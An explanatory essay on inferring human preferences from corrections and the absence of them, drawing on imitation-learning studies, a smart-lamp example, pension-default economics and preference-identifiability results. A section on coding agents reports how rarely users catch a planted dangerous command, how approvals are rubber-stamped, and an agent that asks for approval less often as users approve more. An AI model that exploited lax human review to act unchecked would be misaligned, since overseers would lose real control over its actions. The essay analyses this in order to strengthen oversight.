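The value of B is arbitrary, and Spencer and colleagues set it to 0. In training, the penalty for each violation equals its size. For example, a good-enough action that scores 0.3 adds a penalty of 0.3, and one that scores −0.3 adds nothing. After each run, the program adds the new data to the old and adjusts the score function to minimise the total penalty. HG-DAgger in effect uses only the third constraint. In the fork example, the second constraint penalises the left turn, so EIL learns to turn right.

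The first two constraints determine whether each action's score is above zero, but they don't rank the actions within either group. Suppose the person has left the lamp alone at 30% and 60% during films and has corrected it at 80%. The constraints require Q(30%) ≤ 0, Q(60%) ≤ 0 and Q(80%) > 0. Scores of −3, −1 and 2 satisfy them, and so do −1, −3 and 2. The lamp would pick 30% with the first set of scores and 60% with the second, and the lack of corrections gives no reason to prefer either set. The third constraint does rank actions, but only in the situations where the expert took over.

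Spencer and colleagues accept this limit because, they say, learning a boundary takes far less feedback than learning a policy that is optimal everywhere, which requires asking the expert everywhere. They also prove that, for score functions of a suitable form, the best policy found over many rounds comes close to the lowest average penalty that any single score function could have achieved on the same data. The proof covers the case in which the expert only presses a stop button and never demonstrates a recovery.

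They tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car with a laser sensor, which had to take a sharp right turn without hitting anything. The car chose among 64 short manoeuvres, scoring each by features such as curvature and distance to the nearest obstacle. A human supervisor tried to be as consistent as possible in taking over when a collision seemed likely or the steering was jerky. The program labelled the last 15 steps before each takeover, about three metres of driving, as bad. The table shows how many samples each method needed to avoid collisions consistently, and how well it drove after 24 rounds.

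| Method | Samples of expert driving | All samples | Jerkiness of steering | Average distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | More than 1,680, without success | More than 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| The human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions with less help, but its steering was about 60% jerkier than EIL's, and the car weaved from side to side. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to its training data, which consisted largely of abrupt recoveries. EIL also learned from the smooth stretches that the expert had not corrected. So in this experiment, learning from the uncorrected stretches improved the driving but did not reduce the expert's work. In the simulations, however, EIL needed fewer expert samples than any other method.

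The last column gives the average distance from obstacles, which was 0.675 metres for the human driver and 0.396 metres for the car trained with EIL. The car had learned from the absence of corrections which distances the supervisor considered good enough, and these were much shorter than the distance the supervisor kept when driving. The physical experiment involved only one supervisor and one corner, so the size of the difference may not carry over to other people or tasks.

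### Passive, overactive and late supervisors

How well EIL works depends on when the supervisor intervenes. Spencer and colleagues tested this in simulation by giving an artificial expert an adjustable threshold for stepping in and comparing the learners after 200 time steps. An intermediate threshold gave the best results. An overactive expert took control so often that the learner rarely made a mistake or reached an unfamiliar situation, and it needed more expert samples to learn the same thing. A passive expert almost never took control, so the learner received neither corrections nor demonstrations and failed to learn.

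The person with the lamp is closer to the passive expert. They correct about one decision in 70, so EIL would score nearly every level the lamp has used as good, and the corrections would mark the boundary in only a few situations.

Inconsistency caused a different problem in a racing game, where the artificial expert often gave very different scores to similar situations. As a result, the program labelled some bad situations as good and some good ones as bad. EIL and HG-DAgger both learned faster than DAgger at first, then stopped improving. More data from the same expert would not have helped, because the labels contradicted one another. Spencer and colleagues think a novice supervisor might have a similar effect. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) borrows EIL's division into good and bad states but not its learning method,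 on the grounds that such methods work well only when an expert intervenes consistently.

Even a consistent supervisor may step in late. A robot car might drift off its path for some time before the supervisor brakes in front of a tree. If the program labels only the last moments before the takeover as bad, it counts most of the drift as good enough. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, tested this with human supervisors in three driving simulations. On a busy four-lane highway, the policy trained with EIL crashed or left the road in every run. The policy trained with HG-DAgger, which ignores periods without intervention, did so in 85% of runs. Zhu and colleagues explain that EIL encouraged any behavior that had not drawn an intervention, and its policy drove faster than those of the other methods tested.

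Their own method reduced the rate to 34%. After each takeover, the supervisor rated how late it had come on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a crash that had already happened. The program could then compare stretches of driving. If one supervisor took over in one stretch and an equally strict or stricter supervisor did not intervene in another, the first stretch must have been worse. Silence from a strict supervisor is therefore stronger evidence of good driving than silence from a lax one.

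The highway result is the most extreme of the three. At a roundabout, EIL's failure rate was 30% and HG-DAgger's was 36%, and at an intersection the two were almost equal. So using silences isn't always worse than discarding them, even when takeovers come late. But the three simulations together suggest that a designer should at least find out how quickly people react before counting silence as approval. Zhu and colleagues also assume that supervisors become more tolerant as the policy improves, because they trust it to recover from small errors. If so, silence becomes weaker evidence of approval as it becomes more common.

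EIL uses a takeover to label the steps that came before it. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) instead uses it to label future situations that the program forecasts.

### Modelling the decision to step in

EIL assumes a sharp boundary between what the person corrects and what they leave alone. *MILE* (model-based intervention learning; Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) replaces this boundary with its central formula, which gives the probability that a person steps in.

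Suppose a person watches a robot load a dishwasher and knows what they would do if they took the controls. They compare the value of their own action with the value of what they expect the robot to do, and subtract the effort of taking over:

net benefit = value of own action − expected value of the robot's action − c

Here a high value is good, and c is the intervention cost. A perfectly precise person would step in whenever the net benefit was positive. Real people misjudge, so the model adds a random error drawn from a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The person steps in if the net benefit plus the error is above zero. The chance of this is Φ(net benefit), where Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve that lies below x. The result is

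P(person steps in) = Φ(value of own action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

Statisticians call this a probit model. The person's intended action is unknown, so the program averages the formula over all possible actions, weighting each by its probability under the noisy-rational model.

The middle term is an expectation because a person usually has to step in before seeing what the robot does. Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. The person grabs the controls because they expect the robot to hit the jar, even if it was about to stop. If the jar is plastic, they are less likely to intervene because the possible loss is smaller. So when a person doesn't intervene, it can be because they trusted the robot, even if it then did something they dislike.

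To learn from this model, the program trains two neural networks together. One is the robot's new policy, which also represents the person's own choices. The other, the mental model, estimates what the person expects the robot to do. Under the noisy-rational model with β = 1, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between their log probabilities, so the program can calculate the formula from the policy's probabilities alone, without a separate reward function. Half of the training objective concerns when the person stepped in, and half concerns what they did.

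Silences affect the policy through the first half. If the new policy rates some other action far above the one the person expected from the robot, the formula predicts a takeover. If no takeover happened, training narrows the difference between the two ratings, but only until a silence becomes likely. When c is high, a silence is likely from the start. Some rival methods instead copy the robot's undisturbed actions directly, giving them less or more weight than the human's.

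Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE on a real robot arm that had to put an octagonal block through a matching hole in a wooden box. The initial policy, trained on 120 human demonstrations, could not complete the task. In each round, a person watched three attempts and took over when they wished. MILE reached an 80% success rate after four rounds, or 12 attempts. HG-DAgger and the other imitation methods barely improved with the same amount of data.

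In a separate study, ten people aged 20 to 28 supervised the same task. The model predicted when they would step in better than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds, and better than a rule that always predicted no intervention. The participants intervened about 30–40% of the time, so that rule would have been right in 60–70% of cases. For the lamp, it would be right 98.5% of the time. MILE has therefore worked well with people who intervened more than twenty times as often as the lamp's owner, while they were paying attention to the robot and knew they were teaching it.

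Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model assumes people predict the robot accurately and considers only the current state, whereas a person may wait to see whether the robot recovers. They also tuned c and the size of the random error by hand for each task. In their settings, c was about 0.4 times the size of a typical error in one simulated task and three times in another.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence relevant to the restriction to the current state. It recorded eight people supervising simulated robots in three manipulation tasks, for about 200,000 time steps in all. Relative to the best available action, the robot's actions were nearly identical in quality when people took over and at other times, which suggests that people were not reacting to single bad actions. Takeovers differed from other moments in that the robot had stopped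 making progress, or had begun to lose it, over the preceding stretch.

Teegavarapu and colleagues then built a simulated supervisor that steps in with one probability when recent progress falls below a threshold and with another when it doesn't. They ranked six learning methods with it and with real people, and the two rankings were identical. A simulated supervisor that reacted to single actions matched the human ranking less well. The samples are small, but the finding suggests a silence after one bad action means little, because people give a robot time before stepping in. A designer should probably treat a whole film without corrections as one silence, even if the lamp made three decisions during it.

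### How intervention cost changes what a silence shows

MILE's formula also gives the value of a single silence. The lamp stays at its level once it has acted, so the person can see the result and there is no need to model their expectations. Let the gap be the difference in value between the level the person would choose and the one the lamp has set. With a random error of standard size,

P(silence) = 1 − Φ(gap − c) = Φ(c − gap)

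We can compare a fine setting, with a gap of 0, to a bad one, with a gap of 2. If the reward falls by one point for every ten percentage points, as before, a gap of 2 means the lamp is at 60% when the person wants 40%. The last two columns of the table give likelihood ratios.

| Intervention cost c | P(silence) if fine | P(silence) if bad | Silence, in favour of "fine" | Correction, in favour of "bad" |
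|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 98% | 50% | 2.0 | 22 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 84% | 1.2 | 118 |

At c = 1, a silence is fairly strong evidence that the setting is fine. A designer who started at 50% would now put the chance at 84%. At c = 3, the same silence raises it only to 54%, because the person would probably have stayed on the sofa either way. It takes about ten independent silences at c = 3 to match one at c = 1. Corrections become stronger evidence as c rises, because the more effort a correction takes, the less likely a person is to make one when the setting is fine.

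Even when making a correction takes a lot of effort, silence is evidence against a large error. If the lamp is at 80% and the person would like 40%, the gap is 4, and the chance of silence is only 16% even at c = 3. Silence is then 6.3 times as likely if the brightness is fine as it is if the lamp is that far off. It can therefore take far fewer silences to rule out a glaring light than to distinguish a good one from one that is slightly too bright.

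How strongly a silence indicates approval therefore depends on c, which the designer can partly infer from the number of corrections. At c = 1, the person would correct 16% of fine settings through random error alone, or about 95 in 600 decisions. The lamp received only nine corrections, so c must be higher. The lowest value of c compatible with nine corrections is about 2.2, and at that value the person is only 1.7 times as likely to stay silent when a setting is fine as when it is bad. A designer who treats the lamp's silences as strong approval is assuming a lower c, at which the person would have corrected the lamp far more often.

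The number of corrections sets no upper limit on the cost, however. If all the lamp's decisions are either fine or bad in the sense above, nine corrections could mean any of the following:

- at c = 2.2, the lamp made almost no bad decisions;
- at c = 3, it made about 50;
- at c = 4, it made about 400 out of 600.

More silence at the same rate would not distinguish these cases. The designer needs separate evidence about how much effort a correction takes, for example from asking the person how bad the light would have to be before they got up. Better still, the designer can make corrections easier. Given Lashina's finding about distant controls, a dimmer within reach of the sofa should bring more corrections and make each silence more informative.

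Repeated silences at the same level are weaker evidence than the model implies. It draws a new random error for each decision, so it counts ten silences as ten pieces of evidence. But a person who leaves the lamp at 60% on Monday because it isn't worth getting up will probably do the same on Tuesday. If the person makes no random errors and has an intervention cost of 3, they leave any level within 30 percentage points of their ideal alone. A silence at 60% then means their ideal is between 30% and 90%, and a hundred more silences at 60% don't narrow that range. A single silence at 20% would narrow it to between 30% and 50%. ACHE's occasional tests with a lower light produced this kind of evidence, although the controller used them only to save energy. Silences at two well-separated levels can therefore reveal more than months of silence at one level, provided that the person was in the room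 and noticed both levels.

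## When the absence of a correction is not approval

The calculations so far assume that the person sees every decision the lamp makes. In practice they may be in the kitchen or absorbed in the film, or they may have stopped caring what the lamp does. A designer can allow for this by splitting the correction rate into more parts:

P(correction) = P(bad) × P(notices | bad) × P(acts | bad and noticed) + P(exception)

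The vertical bar means "given that", and the last term covers exceptions.

### What a falling correction rate can mean

Suppose 10% of the lamp's decisions are bad, the person notices half of these and corrects a quarter of those they notice, and exceptions add corrections to another 0.25% of all decisions. The correction rate is then 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.25 + 0.0025 = 0.015, or nine corrections in 600 decisions. Over the next two months, the number falls to five. Any one of the last four rows of the table would explain the fall.

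| | Bad decisions | Share noticed | Share of those acted on | Expected corrections | Bad decisions left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two months | 10% | 50% | 25% | 9 | 53 |
| The lamp has improved | 5% | 50% | 25% | 5 | 26 |
| The person is tired and looks up less | 10% | 25% | 25% | 5 | 56 |
| The person has half given up | 10% | 50% | 12.5% | 5 | 56 |
| The lamp is worse and the person has almost given up | 20% | 50% | 6.25% | 5 | 116 |

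A designer cannot tell from the number of corrections whether the lamp has become twice as good or twice as bad. The count may not mean anything, since five or fewer corrections would occur by chance about 12% of the time if nothing had changed. A user may also reasonably give up on a lamp that doesn't learn. Someone who has dimmed it for six films in a row and finds it at 80% for the seventh has little reason to get up again.

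Some software already acts on a low correction rate. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that adjusts how often it asks for approval. In the evaluation, after a simulated user approved 95% of requests, the agent checked in less often and stopped asking for approval of low-risk plans. It still needed approval for security-sensitive files and other serious risks. That safeguard is important because a user who had stopped reading the requests would also approve about 95% of them. Singh and colleagues mention clinicians who similarly accept nearly all advice without judging it. Asking less often also gives the user fewer chances to show that the agent has misunderstood them.

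### A person who watches a fifth of the time

At an intervention cost of 1, an attentive person leaves a fine setting alone 84% of the time and a bad one 16% of the time, so a silence favours "fine" by 5.3 to 1. Now suppose the person watches only 20% of the time and never corrects what they don't see:

P(silence if fine) = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.84 = 0.97

P(silence if bad) = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.83

The likelihood ratio falls to 1.16. A designer who thought the setting had a 50% chance of being fine would now say 54%.

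Whether many such silences add up depends on how the person's attention varies. If each decision has its own 20% chance of being watched, ten silences have a ratio of about 4.6 (1.16 to the tenth power, before rounding), which takes the designer from 50% to 82%. But the person may be someone who always watches or someone who never does, with a 20% chance of the former. Then

P(ten silences if fine) = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.84¹⁰ = 0.836

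P(ten silences if bad) = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.16¹⁰ = 0.800

and the ratio is only 1.04. The ten silences have mainly shown that nobody is watching, a hypothesis whose probability rises from 80% to about 98%. In this case more silence eventually makes the evidence for "fine" weaker. The ratio peaks at 1.17 after two silences and then falls back towards 1.

Real attention is probably somewhere in between, because people tend to watch or ignore a lamp for a whole evening. A correction shows that the person was paying attention, so their silence about the lamp's other decisions that evening is stronger evidence of approval than silence on an evening with no corrections.

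The share of bad decisions a person corrects limits how strongly their silence can suggest that a decision was fine. If they correct a share h of bad decisions, the chance of silence after a bad decision is 1 − h. The chance of silence after a fine decision is at most 1, so silence is at most 1 / (1 − h) times as likely after a fine decision as after a bad one. For someone who corrects 20% of bad decisions, this likelihood ratio is at most 1.25, even if they never correct a fine one.

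### People who keep the default

People also leave alone things they know about and would prefer to change. Economists have studied this in 401(k) plans, the retirement savings accounts that many American employers offer. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Madrian and Shea examined a company that switched from requiring new employees to sign up to enrolling them automatically. Participation among employees with 3 to 15 months of service rose from 37% to 86%. Nearly two-thirds of the automatically enrolled employees had kept both the default savings rate and the default investment, a combination few employees hired earlier had chosen. Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice.

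*Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reviews these figures and later ones. Another employer raised its default contribution from 3% to 6% of pay. After 15 to 24 months, 28% of employees under the 3% default were saving 3%, compared with 4% of those under the 6% default. A learner that counted silence as approval would conclude that a 3% contribution was seven times as popular in the first group, even though the main difference between the groups was the default.

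Much of this inertia seems to be procrastination. In a survey at a large employer, 68% of employees felt they were saving too little and 24% planned to save more soon, but only 3% did so. When a company made employees choose a contribution by a deadline, participation in the third month was 28 percentage points higher than when they could sign up whenever they liked. Without the deadline, participation took two and a half years to reach the same level. A person who leaves the lamp at 60% for two months may likewise have been meaning to change it since the first week.

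Data on who keeps a default can still put limits on how many people prefer it. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) starts from the people who go against the default, because inertia cannot explain their choice. At the company Madrian and Shea studied, 49.1% of employees joined the retirement plan when they had to sign up, and 14.1% left or stayed out when enrolment was automatic. Employees hired before and after the switch to automatic enrolment were similar, so Goldin and Reck add the two shares and infer that 63.2% would make the same choice under either system. Of these, 77.7% (49.1 / 63.2) prefer to be in the plan.

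The other 36.8% take whatever the default is, so their choices don't reveal what they prefer. The share of all employees who want to be in the plan is therefore between 49.1%, if none of this group do, and 85.9%, if all of them do. Goldin and Reck can narrow this range only by making further assumptions. If people who follow the default have the same preferences as others of the same age, sex, race and pay, the share is 75.0%. If they follow it because the decision matters less to them, the share is 69.2%. The original range also assumes that nobody rejects the default just because it is the default. Without that assumption, the share could be between 35% and 100%.

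The same reasoning works for the lamp, with film evenings in place of employees. Suppose the controller starts the film at 80% brightness on a random half of the evenings and at 40% on the others, and the person either keeps that level or switches to the other one. They dim the lamp on 30% of the evenings that start at 80%, and brighten it on 10% of those that start at 40%. So they would choose the level themselves on 40% of all evenings, and would choose the dimmer one on three-quarters of those. They would leave either level alone on the remaining 60%, so the share of evenings on which the dimmer level is better lies between 30% and 90%.

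### Approvals of coding agents

Approving a coding agent's permission request can be weak evidence of what a person wants, even though the agent cannot continue without an answer, whereas leaving a lamp untouched requires no response. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its prompts. To test how much judgement such approvals involve, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran. Only 13.6% of testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

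With h = 0.136, the likelihood ratio of an approval is at most 1 / (1 − 0.136) = 1.16, about the same as for silence from the person who watches the lamp a fifth of the time. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, an approval lowers the probability of danger to about one in 1,160 at best. After 50 prompts, the ratio is at most 1.05.

The testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than they would be at home. Anthropic also published the result when it was replacing these prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that they work badly. However, independent evidence is consistent with the result. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action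 without a close look. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely, and another sometimes bypassed them.

Even users who read a prompt may not be able to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to their files. The command "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but runs whatever the script contains, so approving the command is not the same as approving its consequences.

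People look more closely at some requests than others. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Approval of a plan is therefore probably stronger evidence of what a user wants than approval of a permission prompt, although nobody has reported how many bad plans users catch.

Interruptions are even harder to interpret. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reposts a study in which Anthropic compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and CFA UK's summary puts the figure for experienced users above 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so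 have less need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. An assessor who looked only at interruptions would conclude that the agent suited people less the longer they used it.

Researchers also treat silence as approval when they build datasets. *SWE-chat* (2026) contains 6,000 real coding sessions with more than 63,000 user prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab uses these sessions to measure whether developers accept an agent's work. A language model reads the developer's next message, and if the developer doesn't push back, the answer counts as accepted. But one kind of pushback in *SWE-chat* is the failure report, in which a user says that a feature the agent claimed to have fixed is still broken. A developer who moves on to another task and tests the feature the next day would at first be counted as accepting the fix.

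### What behaviour alone cannot settle

A person may leave a level alone because they have little desire to change it, because changing it takes too much effort, or because they misjudge it. Under MILE's formula, someone who leaves a level alone 84% of the time may be happy with it (a gap of 0) and have an intervention cost of 1, or dislike it (a gap of 2) and have an intervention cost of 3. The gap could also be 2 and the cost 1, but the person hasn't realised that the glare causes their headaches and so sees nothing to correct.

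*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this problem. It describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's habits, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). For any policy π and any reward function, there is a planner that produces π from that reward function, such as one that ignores the reward function and always produces π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

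For someone who never touches the lamp, at least three explanations fit perfectly:

- they like whatever the lamp does and always choose what they like best;
- they have no preferences about light and leave the lamp alone out of habit;
- they dislike whatever the lamp does and always choose what they like least.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that we cannot rule out the third explanation, however contrived it seems, by preferring the simplest one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. A programmer who has the policy needs only a few extra lines to write any of the three, so all of them are about as short as an explanation can be. Reversing the sign of both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program, so we cannot use simplicity to determine even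 whether a person wants something or its opposite.

A believable account of a person is probably longer, because it has to include the form and strength of each bias. For example, it has to include that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the believable account is longer but do not prove it. Their proofs also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the believable account is the shortest.

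The designer therefore needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that observation cannot supply. The noisy-rational model is a strong assumption of this kind. Goldin and Reck make a weaker one, that people who would choose the same option under either default prefer that option. They acknowledge that this fails if, for example, some employees stay out of the pension plan under either default because they give too little weight to the future.

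Learning preferences from behaviour may still be possible. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will be sufficient, and most people would accept one such assumption, that the lamp's owner doesn't always choose what they like least. But a designer who claims to have learned a preference from the absence of corrections should be able to name the assumption that rules out high effort and poor judgement as explanations.

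### Finding out what a silence meant

A designer can start by recording whether the person saw the action. Suppose a lamp makes ten decisions without being corrected, and its presence sensor shows that the person was there for two of them. If the person's errors are independent, those two silences have a combined likelihood ratio of 5.3 × 5.3 = 28, and the designer can ignore the other eight. Without the sensor, the ratio for all ten silences was at most 4.6.

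For software, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests recording how long people take to approve a proposal, how often they edit or reject one, and whether the screen showed its consequences. The log should also show when the person had no chance to object. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. Nobody has approved the actions taken in those sessions.

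A person who is in the room may still not notice an error, so *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* also recommends testing reviewers with harmless but wrong proposals, which the software blocks before they take effect. Anthropic's experiment was a test of this kind. In a similar test, the lamp could occasionally go to full brightness during a film, although this would annoy the person on a few evenings. The share of these planted errors that the person corrects is an optimistic estimate of h, because planted errors are usually more obvious than real ones.

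Another remedy is to vary the effort a correction takes. Goldin and Reck use the term "decision quality instrument" for anything that changes how easily people depart from a default without changing what they prefer. They illustrate it with invented figures for an online privacy setting. When the setting is difficult to change, 75% of customers would make the same choice under either default, and 53% of these would share their data. When it is easier to change, 95% would choose the same under either default. Only a quarter of the extra 20% would share their data. People who object only when it is easy can therefore want something quite different from those who object anyway.

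Real employees also responded when signing up took less effort. In Beshears and colleagues' review, a simplified sign-up form raised pension participation at two large employers by 10 to 20 percentage points within three months among people who had not been taking part. Many of them had evidently not meant to refuse the pension by not signing up earlier.

Reducing the effort of adjusting the lamp by a known amount isn't enough to tell the two people apart. If a dimmer closer to the sofa lowers the intervention cost by 1, the person who is happy with the light has a cost of 0 and a gap of 0, and the one who dislikes it has a cost of 2 and a gap of 2. Both then leave the lamp alone 50% of the time. If a remote control on the armrest lowers the cost to almost nothing for both, the first still leaves the lamp alone 50% of the time, but the second does so only 2% of the time. The remote would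 not identify a person who hasn't connected the glare with their headaches, because they may need to live with dimmer light for a week before they can judge.

The designer can also ask the person about a random sample of uncorrected decisions. Suppose the designer asks about 30 of the lamp's 590 uncorrected decisions, or one every two days, and the person would have preferred another level in three cases. The best estimate is that 10% of the uncorrected decisions, or 59, were bad, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 27%. If the person had accepted all 30, the true share could still be almost 10%. These estimates are imprecise, but a count of corrections could not provide them. The sample has to be random, because asking only after a correction would mostly cover evenings when the lamp chose badly.

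### Bringing people closer to the learner's model

A designer can tell people how the system will interpret their behaviour, instead of fitting the model to it. The lamp's manual could explain that the controller will reuse a level if the person leaves it unchanged for ten minutes.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this general idea on comparisons, not corrections, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). Participants learned a game in which a vehicle crosses a grid, losing one point per move, gaining one per coin and gaining 50 for reaching the goal. They then chose between pairs of short paths. Because participants had learned the scoring, the researchers knew the reward function and could check which preference model best predicted the answers. Under the partial return model, people prefer the path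 that has earned more points so far. Under the regret model, they prefer the path whose moves are closer to the best available. For example, the partial return model can predict that people will choose a path that collects a coin while heading away from the goal, when the regret model predicts they will choose the other path.

In the first experiment, some of the 124 participants saw the points total beside each path, some saw its regret, and a control group saw neither. Nobody told the first two groups to use the figure, but their answers fitted the corresponding model significantly better than the control group's did. Reward functions learned from their answers also led to near-optimal play more often at nearly all dataset sizes. This shows only that influence is possible, since a designer who could display these figures would already know the reward function.

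The second experiment trained people to calculate either regret or partial return, with ten people in each group. Their answers again moved towards the model they had been taught. The reward functions learned from those answers improved for regret but did comparatively poorly for partial return, so answers that fit the model better don't guarantee a better reward function.

Training also didn't always transfer to a new task. People learned a model in the delivery game and then judged paths in a new spaceship game. Those trained on partial return still followed it more closely than the control group did, but those trained on regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people out, and the regret group did report more trouble concentrating. The control group's answers already fitted the regret model fairly well, which left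 less room for improvement.

A third experiment changed only the wording of the question. This moved people towards either model, but the effect was significant only for some models in some settings.

These results make a short explanation worth trying for the lamp, and they count against anything like a course. But nobody in these experiments had to decide whether to get up and correct something. An explanation also makes more work for the person, who now has to correct levels they would happily have tolerated so that the lamp doesn't repeat them. Some people may overdo this. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm.

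Knowing about a risk does not necessarily make people more attentive. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices approved actions without close review more often than those who were not. Heavy use of agents might explain both the awareness and the approvals, but the finding is still a reason to test whether explaining a risk changes people's behaviour before relying on it to do so.

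### When silence may count as approval

A designer can reasonably count a silence as approval under these conditions:

1. The record shows that the person saw the action or its result, understood what it would do and had time to respond.
2. A correction would have taken little effort compared with the size of the error in question.
3. Recent tests show that the person catches most errors of this kind. For a silence to favour "fine" by 5 to 1, they must catch at least 80%, because the ratio cannot exceed 1 / (1 − h).
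4. The designer counts silences with a common cause only once, such as those from a single film or a run of forty prompts in one session.
5. The person knows that the system learns from what they leave alone, and answers about a random sample of silences confirm that they were mostly content.

If a silence meets the conditions for approval, the person has approved only that action in those circumstances, as good enough. If it doesn't, the designer should leave the estimate of the person's preferences roughly where it was, since the person may have neither approved nor objected.

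The person is present for a fifth of the time, so about 118 of the lamp's 590 silences could meet the first condition, and fewer once the designer counts each film as one silence. As long as the dimmer is across the room, even these can show only that the light was not badly wrong.

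## Generalising from a handful of corrections

Suppose all nine corrections to the lamp express standing preferences. If the person's ideal brightness for each combination of time, day and activity were unrelated to the others, the designer would still know nothing about at least 15 of the 24 combinations.

The designer can do better only by assuming that what is learned in one situation carries over to others. If the ideal brightness depends only on the activity, there are three numbers to learn, and nine corrections give about three for each. If the time, the day and the activity each add or subtract a fixed amount, there are seven numbers (a starting level, three differences between times of day, one between weekdays and weekends, and two between activities), which nine corrections are barely enough to estimate. If every combination has its own ideal brightness, there are 24. Nine noisy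 corrections will seldom show which of these assumptions is right, so the designer largely has to choose.

### Assuming that few features matter

A common assumption is that people care about only a few things. In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) calculate how much this assumption helps in estimating preferences. They consider a person who compares n pairs of options, such as phones, where each option has d features. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, as it was for the robot arm, and the person chooses noisily. The reward is k-sparse if at most k of the weights are nonzero. The error is the squared difference between the estimated and true reward gaps, averaged over the pairs.

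Without the assumption, the lowest error that any method can guarantee is proportional to d/n. With it, the error is proportional to

(k/n) · log(d/k)

The table compares three cases, each with 100 features and the same number of comparisons. It omits constants, which depend on how noisy the person's choices are and how much the options differ, so it shows roughly how the errors compare, not how large they are.

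| Features that matter | Error × n, without constants | Relative to k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| k = 3 | 3 × log(33.3) = 10.5 | 1 |
| k = 30 | 30 × log(3.33) = 36.1 | 3.4 |
| No sparsity assumed | 100 | 9.5 |

Ten times as many relevant features therefore require about 3.4 times as many comparisons. The figure for k = 30 is less certain than the one for k = 3, because the proof that an error this low is achievable holds for k up to d/2, but the proof that no method can do better holds only up to d/8, or 12 features here.

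At n = 9 the constants matter a lot. In the setting that Yao and colleagues use to illustrate them, no reward gap is larger than 1, so a designer who guessed that the person is indifferent to everything would have an error of at most 1. For k = 3, the error bound that the paper guarantees with 95% confidence falls below 1 only after about 17,000 comparisons. Methods usually do much better than such guarantees, and in the paper's experiments the ones that exploited sparsity needed less data. But the formula describes how fast the error shrinks, which is no reason to think that nine comparisons are enough.

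Counting bits is more informative with so few corrections. A comparison supplies at most one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question. There are 161,700 ways to pick three features out of 100, so identifying the three the person cares about takes about 17 bits, more than nine comparisons can supply. Even if we make the stronger assumption that each correction is a choice among six dimmer positions, nine corrections supply at most 23 bits, which would be barely enough if the person never made a mistake. With ten candidate features, there are only 120 ways to pick three, and seven bits are enough. The designer should therefore start with a short list of plausible features.

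### Repairing the designer's first guess

A designer seldom starts from nothing. The lamp's designer already has some idea of how bright a living room should be, and may be wrong in only a few places. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's reward function and learn a term to add to it:

repaired reward = designer's reward + correction term

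Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, starts with a correction term of zero and repeats four steps.

1. The program trains a policy on the current reward function.
2. It pairs runs of this policy with runs of a reference policy, which can be an older or simpler one.
3. A person chooses the better run in each pair.
4. The program adjusts the correction term to fit these choices.

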